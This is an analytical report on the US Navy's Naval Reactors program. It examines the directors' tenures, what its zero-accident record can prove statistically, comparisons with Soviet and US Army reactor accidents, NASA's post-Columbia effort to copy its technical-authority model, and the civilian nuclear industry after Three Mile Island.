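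| Director | In office | Time served |
|---|---|---|
| Hyman Rickover | Early 1949 to January 1982 | About 33 years |
| Kinnaird McKee | February 1982 to October 1988 | 6 years 8 months |
| Bruce DeMars | October 1988 to September 1996 | 7 years 11 months |
| Frank Bowman | September 1996 to November 2004 | 8 years 1 month |
| Kirkland Donald | November 2004 to November 2012 | 8 years |
| John Richardson | November 2012 to August 2015 | 2 years 9 months |
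| James Caldwell | August 2015 to January 2024 | 8 years 5 months |
| William Houston | Since January 2024 | Still serving |

The six directors who followed Rickover and have since left served seven years on average, far longer than the two-year postings he complained about. Four of them stayed for about eight years.

Richardson, the clearest exception, left after less than three years to become Chief of Naval Operations, the officer to whom the director reports in the Navy. Nobody had forced him out over a technical dispute. His promotion may well have helped the office by giving it a superior who understood reactors, but it also showed that the job need not be an officer's last. A director who hopes for promotion has some reason to please the people who can promote him, and a long term was supposed to remove that temptation.

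A director can also serve longer than eight years, as Caldwell did. Houston told senators in May 2024 that he was in the first year of his eight-year term. It should run until January 2032, unless he leaves early or the two secretaries agree to change it.

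## The accident record beside those of the Soviet Navy and the US Army

How much Naval Reactors' clean record proves depends on what the office counts as an accident and how often other operators of military reactors have had them.

### What the office counts

The Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program reported 7,600 reactor-years and 177 million miles traveled for December 2024. Slightly later figures appear in The Canadian Record's *Texas Panhandle Native Retires as Navy Master Chief After 25 Years*, a local newspaper story that ends with the program's standard description of itself. That description lists 273 reactors operated since the program began, more than 7,700 reactor-years and over 178 million miles. The American Nuclear Society's *Access anywhere, anytime* (2026) reports that the distance had passed 179 million miles by April 2026.

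The total grows by nearly 100 reactor-years a year. *Environmental Monitoring and Disposal of Radioactive Wastes from U.S. Naval Nuclear-Powered Ships* (Mueller, Blackburn and Gellender, 2026) lists 69 submarines, 12 aircraft carriers and 3 moored training ships in operation at the end of 2025. With two reactors in each carrier and one in the land-based prototype in New York, that makes 97 reactors.

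The program's public reports don't seem to define "reactor accident". The closest thing to a definition is Mueller and colleagues' explanation that radioactive material could escape only if the fuel melted and the welded boundary around the reactor system ruptured. A melted core would presumably count as an accident even if the boundary held, but many other serious events would not count, including the loss of a submarine.

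The reactors of Thresher and Scorpion are still on the floor of the Atlantic. Surveys found low levels of radioactive cobalt in the sediment near both wrecks. It came from the cooling systems, where tiny particles of worn metal become radioactive as they pass through the core. The highest reading in 1998 was less than a tenth of the sediment's natural radioactivity. No sample showed a release from the fuel, so neither loss was a reactor accident by the office's standard.

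Naval Reactors compiles its own accident record. Its staff write the annual reports, its director approves them, and its Knolls laboratory wrote the detailed reports on the two wrecks. Outsiders make some measurements. Washington State's health department was still sampling jointly with the Puget Sound shipyard in July 2025. The Environmental Protection Agency also used to survey harbors, and its findings agreed with the Navy's, but its latest reports date from 2005. Naval Reactors published no edition of its own overview from 2021 to 2024, according to a catalog entry for the *2025 NNPP Annual Report (Gray Book)* (2025).

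A core that melted in port and contaminated a harbor would be hard to hide, because too many people could detect the contamination. Damaged fuel that stayed inside a submarine's plant at sea would be much easier to keep secret, and outsiders have to trust the office about whether that has happened.

### What zero accidents can prove

Suppose every reactor has the same small chance of an accident each year, which we can call *r*, and that one accident doesn't make another more likely. The probability of having no accidents in *N* reactor-years is then e^(−*rN*). To find the highest rate that a clean record leaves reasonably open, statisticians often set this probability at 5 percent:

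e^(−*rN*) = 0.05, so *r* = 2.996/*N*, or about 3/*N*

If the true rate were any higher, the Navy would have had a better than 95 percent chance of at least one accident by now.

In 2003 the office reported 5,500 reactor-years. Dividing 3 by 5,500 gives about 1 in 1,800, so the record then excluded only rates above one accident per 1,800 reactor-years. With 7,700 reactor-years, that upper limit is about 1 in 2,600, so more than twenty further years without an accident have lowered it by less than a third.

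A fleet of 97 reactors with a rate of 1 accident in 2,600 reactor-years would have an accident roughly every 27 years. The true rate may well be far lower, but the count alone can't show it. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's goal for civilian power reactors is no more than one damaged core per 10,000 reactor-years. To demonstrate that rate by this method, the Navy would need 30,000 reactor-years without an accident, which would take the present fleet about 230 more years.

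The accident count does not clearly show that the Navy has been safer than the civilian industry. American power stations have run for about 5,000 reactor-years and have had one large core meltdown, at Three Mile Island. At that rate, the Navy would have had about 1.5 accidents by now on average, with roughly a one in five chance of having none.

The calculation also makes two generous assumptions. The first is that every reactor-year carried the same chance of an accident, though a reactor from 1955 did not have the same chance as one from 2025. If only the 2,200 or so reactor-years since 2003 are evidence about the office as it is now, the bound rises to about 1 in 730. The second is that the reactors are independent, though those of the same design can share a fault and their operators all come from the same schools. A mistake in a shared design or in training could affect dozens of ships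 together, so 97 reactors running for a year provide less evidence than 97 separate tests.

The upper bound also depends on what counts as an accident. Someone could reasonably count Thresher, because the shutdown of its reactor took away its best means of reaching the surface. With one accident in 7,700 reactor-years, the upper bound becomes 4.74/*N*, or about 1 in 1,600 per reactor-year.

Routine radiation doses are more informative than the absence of reactor accidents. *Occupational Radiation Exposure from U.S. Naval Nuclear Plants and Their Support Facilities* (Mueller, Caskey and Bradford, 2026) reports that nobody in the program has received more than 2 rem in a year since 1979, while the federal limit for workers is 5. The combined dose to everyone in the program in 2025 was about 2 percent of its 1966 peak, although the Navy had 17 percent more nuclear ships. Luck can't explain an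 improvement that shows up across thousands of separate measurements over decades. The improvement is evidence of good shielding and careful maintenance, but it is weaker evidence about the chance that a core will melt.

### Three Soviet submarines

Like the US Navy, the Soviet Navy ran pressurized-water reactors in its submarines, starting in the late 1950s, and faced the same physical hazards. It built more than 200 nuclear submarines. Three of its reactor accidents show how different the outcomes could be.

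K-19 was the first Soviet nuclear submarine to carry ballistic missiles, and the shipyard had built it in a hurry to catch up with the Americans. On July 4, 1961, in the North Atlantic, a pipe in the cooling system of one of its two reactors began to leak. The pressure collapsed and the pumps failed. The crew shut the reactor down, but its fuel kept producing heat, and the designers had not included a backup system to cool it.

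The captain, Nikolai Zateyev, sent men into the reactor compartment to build one. They worked in short shifts and welded together a pipe to carry fresh water to the core. The water brought the temperature down, but the men had no proper protection from the radiation, and eight of the crew died within three weeks. Accounts differ on how many more died from the radiation later and on what caused the leak. Most blame the shipyard, either for careless welding near the pipe that leaked or for putting too much pressure on it in a test.

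K-27 was an experimental attack submarine. A molten mixture of lead and bismuth cooled its two reactors, which let the designers make them smaller. The metal had to stay very clean, because oxygen turned some of it into solid slag. On May 24, 1968, slag blocked the flow through part of one core. The power suddenly fell, and about a fifth of the fuel overheated and failed. Radioactive gas spread through the submarine, and nine of the crew died. The Soviet Navy never repaired K-27 and sank it in shallow Arctic water in 1982.

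The accident on K-431 happened on August 10, 1985, in a shipyard at Chazhma Bay, near Vladivostok. Workers had just refueled one of the submarine's reactors and found that the lid leaked. They raised the lid again with a crane on a service ship, without properly securing the control rods attached to it. A passing boat's wake apparently rocked the crane. The lid rose too far and pulled the rods with it, and the chain reaction started at once. A steam explosion threw fresh fuel out of the submarine and killed ten people.

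The Soviet Navy had already had a very similar accident in February 1965, when workers refueling the submarine K-11 at Severodvinsk raised a reactor's lid and accidentally started a chain reaction. Twenty years later, the workers at Chazhma Bay either did not know about that danger or did not take it seriously enough. The Soviet government kept its submarine accidents secret from the public until around 1990, and that secrecy may also have kept other shipyards from learning the lesson of K-11.

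The Soviet Navy's rate of reactor accidents was almost certainly higher than the US Navy's. Published estimates put Soviet and Russian naval experience at roughly 6,000 reactor-years, though outsiders can't check the figure. If an accident had been equally likely in each American and Soviet reactor-year, the chance that all three of these accidents would happen to the Soviets is about 8 percent, which is suggestive but not conclusive. Adding K-11 and another accidental startup, on the submarine K-320 in 1970, lowers the chance to below 2 percent. The Soviets had other reactor accidents too, which makes equal rates even less likely.

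### The Army's reactor in Idaho

The US Army wanted small reactors to supply heat and electricity to remote posts, such as radar stations in the Arctic. It tested one design, SL-1, at the same Idaho station where the Navy had built its submarine prototype. On the night of January 3, 1961, two soldiers and a Navy electrician were preparing to restart SL-1 after a holiday shutdown. They had to lift the central control rod about four inches by hand to reconnect it to its motor, but one of them lifted it about twenty inches.

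SL-1 was built to produce 3 megawatts of heat, but its power rose to nearly 20,000 megawatts in about four thousandths of a second. The water around the core flashed into steam and shot upward, lifting the whole reactor vessel about nine feet. All three men died, so nobody could confirm why the rod came out so far. The most likely explanation is that it had stuck and then came free when the man pulled harder.

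The design made the mistake possible, because pulling out a single rod could start the reactor and the maintenance procedure required someone to move that rod by hand. Later American rules required a reactor to stay shut down even with its most powerful rod stuck all the way out. SL-1 had also shown plenty of warning signs. Its rods had been sticking more and more often, and strips of boron, an element that absorbs neutrons, were crumbling inside the core. As the boron fell away, the reactor became easier to start.

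Responsibility for SL-1 was divided among several organizations. Argonne had designed it, and a private company, Combustion Engineering, operated it with a military crew under an Atomic Energy Commission contract supervised by the Commission's Idaho office. The company had no supervisor at the reactor on the night of the accident. Several organizations knew about the sticking rods or the crumbling boron, and any of them could have asked for a shutdown. By contrast, Rickover had threatened in 1950 to take his prototype elsewhere rather than let the manager of the Idaho station control its construction.

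The Army built only eight reactors, which probably ran for fewer than 100 reactor-years in total. Even at the highest accident rate consistent with the naval record, they would have had about a 4 percent chance of an accident. That comparison is a little unfair, because people study the Army's program partly because of SL-1. It is fairer to compare the two services in 1961, when the Navy was also new to reactors. The Navy had far more of them and had not had an accident like SL-1.

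### Which explanation fits

Naval Reactors credits its success to strong central technical leadership, thorough training, conservative design and high standards throughout. Outsiders can also point to its funding, its selection of staff, its slow pace of change and its lack of commercial competitors.

In 1995, Paul Bierly and J.-C. Spender argued in *Culture and High Reliability Organizations* that American nuclear submarines depended on strict rules combined with a strong shared culture, so that crews would notice what the rules had missed. In 2008, they and Scott Gallagher compared American and Soviet attack submarines from 1970 to 2000 in *Innovation and Learning in High-Reliability Organizations*. The Americans mostly improved a few designs step by step, while the Soviets ran several design bureaus in parallel and tried bolder ideas, such as titanium hulls and liquid-metal-cooled reactors.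 This produced some very fast and deep-diving Soviet submarines, but each new design also brought faults that crews had not seen before.

Their comparison explains why the two navies learned at different rates, but it can't settle which cause mattered most. It covers only attack submarines, which K-19 and K-431 were not, and it starts after the accidents on K-19 and K-27. The accidents allow a rougher test. If another program shared a feature with Naval Reactors and still had a bad accident, that feature alone can't have been enough to prevent one.

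| Possible explanation | Soviet Navy | US Army in 1961 |
|---|---|---|
| One technical office in charge of design, training and operation | No; ministries, design bureaus and the fleet shared the work | Only partly |
| One head for offices in two agencies | No | Yes |
| Conservative design | Often not | Not in SL-1's control rods |
| Plenty of money | For building submarines, yes | Much less than the Navy |
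| Highly selected, long-serving staff | Officers, but many conscripts | Trained servicemen on ordinary postings |
| Slow change | No | No; mostly different designs |
| No commercial competition | Yes | Yes |

The clearest result is that giving one officer a post in both agencies evidently wasn't enough. Lawrence Suid explains in his history, *The Army's Nuclear Power Program*, that the Army also gave one officer a position in both the service and the Commission, as Rickover had. But that officer did not have Rickover's control over the people who designed and ran the reactors.

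Freedom from commercial competition can't explain the difference either, because neither the Soviet Navy nor the US Army sold reactors. But it may still be necessary for a good safety record. None of these programs risked losing customers to a rival company if it paused for repairs, so we can't tell how Naval Reactors would have behaved under that pressure. The Soviet Navy did compete with the American one, and the rush to finish K-19 shows that military rivalry can harm safety just as much.

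Conservative design mattered in some of these accidents. A backup cooling system would probably have saved the men on K-19, and a different arrangement of rods would have saved the three men at SL-1. The Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program describes its own reactors as "small and relatively uncomplicated" and able to ride out ordinary disturbances without immediate action by the crew. It tried liquid-metal cooling once, in Seawolf, and used water in every later ship. The Soviets built another class of submarines with lead-bismuth reactors even after K-27. But water cooling alone did not prevent accidents, since K-19 and K-431 both had water-cooled reactors.

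It is harder to test whether money explains the difference in accident records. The Department of Energy's *Naval Reactors FY 2027 Congressional Justification* requests $194.6 million for regulation, compliance and protection at the laboratories alone, 8.4 percent more than in 2026. The Army's program never had resources close to the Navy's. But the Soviet Union spent heavily on submarines and still sent K-19 to sea without backup cooling. Naval Reactors also puts off some costs. Admiral Houston told senators in April 2026 that it had about $7 billion in environmental liabilities and that many of its main buildings dated from the late 1940s.

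Selecting good people can't have been enough, because the men who saved K-19 were brave and resourceful. The benefit of keeping them for a long time is clearer. Houston described a "career-for-life" workforce that had recently refueled two Los Angeles-class submarines, after a gap of almost 15 years, with cores that had been in storage for decades. That work would have been much more dangerous for an organization that had lost its older engineers, and the workers at Chazhma Bay in 1985 needed the same kind of experience.

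Slow change, long careers and central control probably strengthen one another. Engineers who stay for thirty years learn more from a design that lasts as long, and a central office can refuse a new design that nobody understands yet. The US Navy had all three features and the other two programs largely lacked them, so we can't tell from these comparisons how much each contributed. A better test would change only one feature. Thresher's pipes came close to that, because the same shipyard welded the joints covered by Rickover's rules and brazed most of the others.

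### Falsified tests, a leak and stolen answers

The Navy's reactor program has also had failures, none of which damaged a core. They show how well the office finds out what its people are doing.

In 2007, sailors on the attack submarine USS Hampton skipped the required daily tests of the chemistry of the reactor's cooling water for about a month and wrote false results in the log. Impurities in this water can slowly corrode the plant. Inspectors found the gaps in September, during a routine examination near the end of a deployment. The Navy disciplined several of the crew, and in October it removed the captain, Commander Michael Portland. Officials said the missed tests had not harmed the reactor.

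The following summer, while USS Houston was in dry dock at Pearl Harbor, water from a leaking valve spilled onto a sailor's leg. The Navy found that the valve had probably been leaking slightly radioactive water since June 2006, including during visits to ports in Japan, Guam and Hawaii. It told the Japanese government about the leak, because Japan had accepted visits by nuclear ships on the understanding that they did not pollute its harbors.

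The Navy estimated the total release at less than half a millionth of a curie, a unit of radioactivity. That is about 4,000 times less than the 0.002 curie that Mueller and colleagues use as the upper limit for the whole program's yearly releases near shore. The leak was too small to hurt anyone or to show up in those totals. But crews and inspectors had missed a faulty valve for two years and found it only when the ship was out of the water.

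The cheating at Charleston was more serious, because it involved the people who taught others to run reactors. Senior sailors on the training site's staff had to pass written exams before they could supervise a watch in the engine room. Some shared the answers. In early 2014 a sailor who was offered the answers reported it. Admiral Richardson, then the director, publicly announced the investigation within days. At first the Navy suspected about 30 people. By August it had implicated 78 and was removing at least 34 of them. Investigators had by then traced the cheating back to at least 2007.

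These cases should lower our confidence in the office's examinations, since a ring of instructors got around one of them for seven years. To its credit, the office found all three problems through its own people and did not hide them afterward. But it found the false logs within weeks and the other two problems only after years. The fleet had no reactor accident during the cheating, so either the other safeguards made up for it or written tests matter less to safety than the office believes.

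### The 1991 review

Before the broad review of the early 1990s, the General Accounting Office had examined 17 allegations by two former instructors at a training reactor in Windsor, Connecticut (GAO, 1980). The instructors complained about asbestos dust, valves that leaked radioactive water and steam, and frequent malfunctions that shut down the plant.

The later review also began with allegations that employees had received too much radiation, that reactor designs were unsafe, and that the office handled asbestos and waste carelessly. A House subcommittee chairman requested it partly because, as GAO noted, the program had received little outside oversight. In April 1991 the auditors reported that the laboratories and prototype sites fully met federal and state standards for radioactive releases, and they found no sign that anyone had exceeded the annual radiation limit (GAO, *Nuclear Health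 and Safety*, 1991). Their final report that August judged the procedures for protecting workers and the environment adequate (GAO, *Nuclear Health and Safety*, 1991).

The auditors had repeatedly told the same committee about problems elsewhere in the Department of Energy, but said it was a pleasure to discuss "a positive program in DOE", in testimony quoted on an alumni page for GAO (1991). The contrast is useful evidence about structure because Naval Reactors and the department's troubled weapons sites had the same Secretary and answered to the same committees of Congress. But Naval Reactors also had a narrower job and much newer problems than the sites that had made plutonium since the war.

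Secrecy limits how far the public can rely on the review. The designs the auditors saw are classified, so outsiders can't check how they dealt with the charge that a reactor was unsafe. The auditors also worked largely from the office's own exposure records and incident reports, so a crew that falsified its log, as USS Hampton's did later, could have deceived them too.

Later outside praise adds little to the accident record. In *National Nuclear Security Administration*, the White House budget office rated the program "Effective", its highest grade, for clear goals and good management. The office was judging administration and did not inspect any reactors.

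### What 2025 and 2026 have added

Admiral Houston told senators in April 2026 that "transparent regulatory oversight" strengthened trust in the office, but most of the checks that Mueller and colleagues describe are internal. Headquarters sends representatives and inspectors, and each shipyard also has its own auditing group, separate from the people who control radiation. Mueller and colleagues also report that no event in 2025 had radiological effects on the public outside the program's ships and sites.

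The office's figures for ordinary workplace accidents look good too. In their safety report, Mueller and colleagues give an injury and illness rate of 0.73 cases per 200,000 hours worked in 2025, against 2.6 for American industry as a whole in 2024. The comparison somewhat favors the office, because many of its laboratory employees work at desks. Reported near misses have also been falling for nearly 20 years, which could mean that the work has become safer or that people report less. The office is solely responsible for occupational safety at its laboratories.

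No lapse comparable to the cheating at Charleston seems to have become public in 2025 or 2026. But that cheating stayed hidden for seven years, so two years without a public report are weak evidence that nothing similar happened. GAO's 2026 study examined the cost of cleaning up old sites, and no outside body appears to have repeated the broad safety review of 1991.

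## NASA's attempt to copy the model after Columbia

NASA was already studying the Navy's methods when the space shuttle Columbia broke apart on February 1, 2003, killing all seven people aboard. The board that investigated the accident then told NASA to adopt the method the board considered most important, which was to separate technical authority from program management.

### Who could waive a requirement

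A shuttle rode into space on the side of a large fuel tank coated with insulating foam. About 82 seconds after Columbia's launch, a piece of foam broke off and made a hole in the front edge of the left wing. Sixteen days later, as Columbia returned through the atmosphere, hot gas entered the hole and melted the wing from the inside.

Foam had been hitting shuttles for 22 years, and managers had come to treat the damage as a maintenance problem. In October 2002, foam hit a booster rocket on another flight, coming from the same part of the tank as the foam that later hit Columbia. Managers let the next shuttle fly with a justification that the head of Columbia's mission management team later called "lousy". When launch films showed the strike on Columbia, engineers asked for pictures of the wing in orbit. Managers refused, so the engineers had to show that the wing was in danger without them.

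The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) blamed NASA's organization as much as the foam strike. Its main finding was that a single program controlled cost, schedule, safety, technical requirements and waivers, so the program's managers could excuse the shuttle from a requirement that threatened their own launch date. The program was tracking 4,222 possible failures that would destroy the shuttle and kill the crew, and it had granted waivers for 3,233 of them. More than a third of those waivers had not been reviewed in ten years.

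NASA had safety offices, but the shuttle program paid for most of their work and decided how much of it to buy. One safety official at the Johnson Space Center in Houston advised the program's manager and also ran a review meant to give headquarters an independent opinion, so he was in effect reviewing himself.

NASA had heard this criticism before. After the Challenger accident of 1986, a presidential commission recommended a safety office with direct authority across the agency. NASA created the office but did not give it that authority. GAO complained in 1990 that the safety staff at NASA's field centers still got most of their money from the activities they oversaw. In 2002 a task force proposed giving an independent safety office one of three "keys" to each launch, so that the office could stop a launch by refusing to sign off.

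The shuttle program's budget was a problem as well as its structure. The budget had lost 40 percent of its purchasing power in a decade, according to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board. An independent engineer with a veto would still have needed funding for staff to do the analysis.

### Three organizations to learn from

The board wanted to compare NASA with organizations that ran dangerous machines and had few accidents. It chose Naval Reactors, SUBSAFE and the Aerospace Corporation, which checks rockets for the Air Force. The Navy was a natural choice because submarines, like spacecraft, are complex machines that carry people where they could not otherwise survive. It was also convenient to study because NASA's staff had already written an interim report on SUBSAFE. The board's other sources on the Navy included a retired admiral and a book by one of Rickover's former senior engineers,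 so it heard mostly from people who admired these programs.

The Aerospace Corporation, a nonprofit with about 3,200 employees in 2003, has advised the government since 1960. Its staff followed each launch from the design requirements to the countdown, using their own laboratories and calculations, and then told the Air Force in a letter whether the rocket was ready. The board considered them free from cost and schedule pressure.

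The Columbia Accident Investigation Board reported a failure rate of 2.9 percent for launches under this system and 14.6 percent for commercial launches. It credited the corporation's work with significantly reducing engineering errors. The figures are weak evidence for that claim, though it may be true. They came from a briefing at the corporation's own forum in 2002, and the board did not say which rockets or how many launches they covered. New rockets fail more often than established ones, so some of the gap could be because a larger share of the commercial launches used new rockets.

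Luck could also explain part of the gap. If the percentages come from simple counts, one failure in 35 Air Force launches and six in 41 commercial launches would match them almost exactly. If both groups were equally reliable, a gap at least that large in the Air Force's favor would still occur about 8 percent of the time.

At a later public hearing, a nuclear safety official said that NASA's uncrewed rockets had done even better than the Air Force's. He said their managers also used independent engineers, quietly borrowed from elsewhere in NASA to avoid the attention of budget cutters. If he was right, independent review may well help, but it doesn't require a separate corporation.

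### What the board recommended

The board told NASA to create an independent technical authority for the shuttle. It would have these main powers:

- setting the technical standards for every part of the program
- granting all waivers, with nobody else able to do so
- analyzing hazards, including those that arise when several systems interact
- deciding which events count as anomalies
- verifying independently that each shuttle was ready to launch

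Headquarters would pay for the authority directly, and it would have no responsibility for cost or schedule.

The power to define an anomaly could have made a difference for Columbia. NASA's problem database included foam strikes only if someone had declared them anomalies, which hid how often they happened. An independent engineer could have declared the October 2002 strike an anomaly and demanded a proper explanation before the next flight.

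The Columbia Accident Investigation Board required NASA to produce a detailed plan for the new authority before the shuttle flew again, but did not require the authority to be working by then. The board predicted that people inside NASA would resist the changes it recommended. Sherwood Boehlert, who chaired the House Committee on Science's hearing *The Columbia Accident Investigation Board Report* (2003), said that NASA was already publicizing changes to its safety organization that did not seem to fix the problems the board had found.

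The recommendation also left out much of what protects Naval Reactors. The board thought carefully about who should control waivers, but much less about how that person would keep the job after refusing one. It did not propose a fixed term or required qualifications for the head of the new authority, and it did not ask Congress to put the authority into law. It also mistook the Naval Reactors director's eight-year term for a guaranteed minimum.

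### Was Naval Reactors an example of separation?

The board wrote that both Navy programs separated technical authority from program management. This was true of SUBSAFE. But a month earlier, NASA's own staff had concluded that Naval Reactors was organized more like the shuttle program than like SUBSAFE. Kauffman, of Naval Reactors, had signed that comparison as accurate. It described how each organization settled technical questions in 2003:

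| Organization | Who decides | What others can do | Where disputes go |
|---|---|---|---|
| Space shuttle program | The program manager | Engineering and safety directors advise but have no veto | To senior NASA managers, by several routes |
| Naval Reactors | The head of the responsible technical section | Other sections can withhold agreement | To the director |
| New submarines, outside the reactor plant | The program manager, from options that the technical authority accepts | The technical authority must agree | To an assistant secretary of the Navy |

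Putting one person in charge of safety, cost and schedule can't by itself explain the loss of Columbia, because Naval Reactors did the same and reported no reactor accidents.

The important difference was lower in the hierarchy, where a shuttle manager with a launch date made the decision after engineers had advised him, whereas at Naval Reactors an engineer made it after consulting the project officer. Naval Reactors also supplies plants to a fleet that can't overrule it on reactor safety, while NASA was largely its own customer because it needed shuttle flights to build the International Space Station.

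The board's description of Naval Reactors makes more sense if "program management" means the people who build and operate the Navy's ships, since the office is independent of them. But copying that arrangement would have meant giving engineers control of the whole shuttle, including its budget and schedule, and protecting them from the rest of NASA. The board recommended almost the opposite. Its rules would have barred the director of Naval Reactors from leading the new authority, because he is responsible for the cost and schedule of his reactors.

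SUBSAFE matched the recommendation better, and a board member later said the board's idea about waivers had come from SUBSAFE. But SUBSAFE also depended on the Navy writing requirements that builders could meet. NASA's staff found that their agency often treated requirements as goals, expected designs to miss some of them, and issued waivers for those. An independent engineer who inherited thousands of waivers could not examine them all quickly, so she would have to approve most of them on trust or ground the shuttle.

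### The costs of independence

NASA's staff saw a drawback in adding people with a veto. Each one would reduce the program manager's authority, and with it his accountability for the result. Responsibility for safety would then move up to whoever supervised both the manager and the people with vetoes.

At the hearing, another nuclear safety official worried that a program's engineers might send every difficult question to the independent group and neglect their own analysis. The board member replied that the program manager would still be responsible for daily operations, and that most decisions would not need a waiver. He admitted that the board had told NASA what to do but not how, and that NASA was struggling with this question.

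Independent reviewers may also know too little. NASA's staff sorted reviewers into six levels of independence, from 0 to 5, and observed that the more independent ones often had less current knowledge. The staff put Naval Reactors' head of reactor safety at level 2 and NASA's Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel, which Congress created after a 1967 fire killed three Apollo astronauts, at level 3.

The panel's higher level did not make it more effective. In 1996 it reviewed NASA's plan to hand much of the shuttle's daily work to a single contractor, and found that the change had not created unacceptable risks. Three years later, after several close calls, another team warned that cost cutting was weakening NASA's control of risk. Naval Reactors' head of reactor safety ranks lower but works much closer to the decisions.

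### Warrant holders and field centers

NASA came closest to the board's design in 2005. Its chief engineer became the independent technical authority and, borrowing the Navy's term, issued warrants to senior engineers. Some warrants covered a whole system, such as the shuttle, and others an engineering discipline. If the fuel tank's managers wanted to fly with foam that did not meet a standard, they now had to persuade a warrant holder who did not work for their program.

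A task group under two former astronauts, Thomas Stafford and Richard Covey, checked whether NASA was ready to fly again. It judged that NASA had fully met 12 of the board's 15 conditions for doing so. The organizational plan met the board's condition, although NASA had not yet carried out most of it. The three conditions not fully met concerned hardware, including the loss of debris from the tank. Seven members of the group added a much harsher assessment of NASA's leadership and engineering discipline. One of them, William Wegner, had been Rickover's deputy.

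When the shuttle Discovery flew in July 2005, another large piece of foam broke off its tank but missed the shuttle. The new warrant holders had been in place for only months, so the foam loss is weak evidence of how well they would have worked in the long run.

NASA's administrator, Michael Griffin, redesigned the system in 2006. He gave technical authority to the directors of the field centers, who delegated it to engineers there. Engineering, safety and health each had its own chain of authority up to the administrator. This put decisions closer to the people who knew the machines, which was a sensible response to the problem of uninformed reviewers. But a center depends on NASA's programs for much of its work, so its director has a reason to keep program managers happy.

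NASA's rules since then have required the technical authority to formally agree to decisions that leave a risk to safety. The people who will face the danger, such as astronauts, must also consent. When a program manager and the technical authority disagree, they can appeal as high as the administrator. The manager may continue "at risk" during the appeal as long as their superiors know, whereas under SUBSAFE the manager has to wait.

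The shuttle made 22 more flights before it retired in 2011, and every crew returned safely. This is weaker evidence for the reforms than it seems. NASA had lost two shuttles in its first 113 flights, and if the risk per flight had stayed the same, it would still have had about a two in three chance of completing 22 flights safely.

The old conflict came back in the program building NASA's new moon rocket and crew capsule. In 2017 GAO found that officials who held technical authority there also had management jobs in the program. They could therefore have to judge a risk as engineers while worrying about its effect on their own schedules. GAO recommended that NASA stop giving the same person both roles.

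### Starliner

On June 5, 2024, NASA sent Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams to the space station on the first crewed flight of Starliner, a capsule that Boeing had designed and built. Several of its thrusters failed as it approached the station. The flight was planned for 8 to 14 days but lasted 93, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *NASA, Boeing address findings from Starliner crewed flight test investigation* (2026). Boeing thought the capsule could safely carry the astronauts home. NASA disagreed and brought it back empty, and the two astronauts returned in a SpaceX capsule in March 2025.

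An investigation team completed its report on Starliner's crewed flight test in November 2025, according to Space & Defense's *NASA Releases Report on Starliner Crewed Flight Test Investigation*. NASA published it on February 19, 2026. The team blamed the agency's leadership and culture as well as the hardware, and NASA put the flight in the same mishap category as Challenger and Columbia, according to Astronomy's *NASA report declares Starliner incident a type A mishap* (2026). Unlike those two accidents, the Starliner flight killed nobody. Administrator Jared Isaacman wrote to NASA's staff that the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel would brief Congress within a week, NASASpaceflight (2026) reported.

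Technical authority was not one of the headline causes, so the investigation does not clearly show how well the system Griffin created worked. But Military & Aerospace Electronics also listed gaps in qualification, the process of proving that hardware will work in the conditions it will face. Checking that proof is a central part of technical authority. Isaacman acknowledged the agency's part in a statement published by NASA: "While Boeing built Starliner, NASA accepted it and launched two astronauts to space."

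The lesson for NASA depends on whether the engineers with technical authority missed the gaps or objected and were overruled. If they missed them, NASA needed to know more about Boeing's hardware, and a stronger veto would have helped very little. The decision to bring Starliner back without its crew is more encouraging, because NASA rejected Boeing's judgment even though this embarrassed both of them. But by then the thrusters had visibly failed and another capsule could bring the crew home. Rejecting Starliner before launch would have been harder, because NASA would have had to delay the flight over a problem that might never appear.

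### What NASA kept

NASA still has engineers outside its programs who must approve certain waivers and risks, and it has a formal route for dissent. It also has the NASA Engineering and Safety Center, which it founded in 2003 to investigate technical problems independently. Headquarters pays for the center, so its engineers can study a program's problems without needing money from the program's manager. They can tell the manager he is wrong but have no authority to refuse a waiver.

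NASA did not keep the single authority with sole control over waivers. Sean O'Keefe, the administrator who introduced the warrants, left in February 2005, and his successor replaced them in 2006. NASA created its present system through its own policies and could change it the same way, so the system lacks the legal protection that Naval Reactors has.

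## The nuclear power industry's attempt to copy it after Three Mile Island

The American nuclear power industry's attempt to borrow from the nuclear navy is the closest precedent for private companies. In 1979 the industry consisted of dozens of separate companies, mostly with private shareholders, and nobody could give all of them orders. NASA, by contrast, was one agency that its administrator could reorganize by order.

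### The accident

At about 4 a.m. on March 28, 1979, the pumps stopped feeding water to the steam generators of the second reactor at Three Mile Island, a power station near Harrisburg, Pennsylvania. The reactor shut itself down within seconds, and a relief valve opened to let off pressure, as designed. The valve then stuck open, and cooling water escaped through it for more than two hours. A light in the control room went out when the valve received the signal to close, so the operators thought it had closed.

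Emergency pumps started automatically and could have replaced the lost water. But the operators judged the amount of water by the level in the pressurizer, a tank connected to the reactor. That level was rising because steam was forming elsewhere in the system. They had been trained never to let the tank fill completely, so they cut back the pumps. Water boiled away from part of the core, and about half of the core melted. Most of the radioactive material stayed inside the building.

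Officials took days to understand how bad the damage was. In *Three Mile Island* (2004), a history sponsored by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the chapter on Thursday is titled "The Danger Is Over for People Off Site" and the chapter on Friday is titled "Going to Hell in a Handbasket."

The industry had a warning in September 1977, when the same kind of valve stuck open at Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant with a reactor from the same manufacturer. The operators there also cut back the emergency pumps, but the plant avoided a similar accident because the reactor was running at low power and someone noticed the open valve in time. Engineers at the manufacturer wanted to warn other plants, but no warning reached Three Mile Island.

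All four men in the control room at Three Mile Island when the accident began had served in the nuclear navy. Hiring people Rickover had trained was evidently not enough to prevent an accident, at least when a utility had them run a different plant with weaker training and procedures.

### What Rickover told Congress

Two months after the accident, a House subcommittee asked Rickover how he kept naval reactors safe. In his prepared testimony (*Statement of Admiral H. G. Rickover, USN*, 1979), he declined to judge Three Mile Island. He said that not all the facts were known, that there might be lawsuits over the cost, and that naval and civilian plants differed in design and operation.

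He did explain some of the differences between naval and civilian plants. A naval plant has to withstand shocks far greater than the earthquakes that civilian designers plan for, and it has to change power much faster. Naval plants had large safety margins partly because of these demands. By contrast, the steam generators at Three Mile Island held so little water that they boiled nearly dry within about two minutes, which gave the operators little time to think.

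Naval operators trained for a year before joining their first ship. Boards examined the crews every year and gave each ship a grade, which Rickover discussed with the captain by telephone. Civilian plants had no comparable system in 1979. Their operators had to pass a government licensing exam, but nobody regularly graded how well a whole plant was run.

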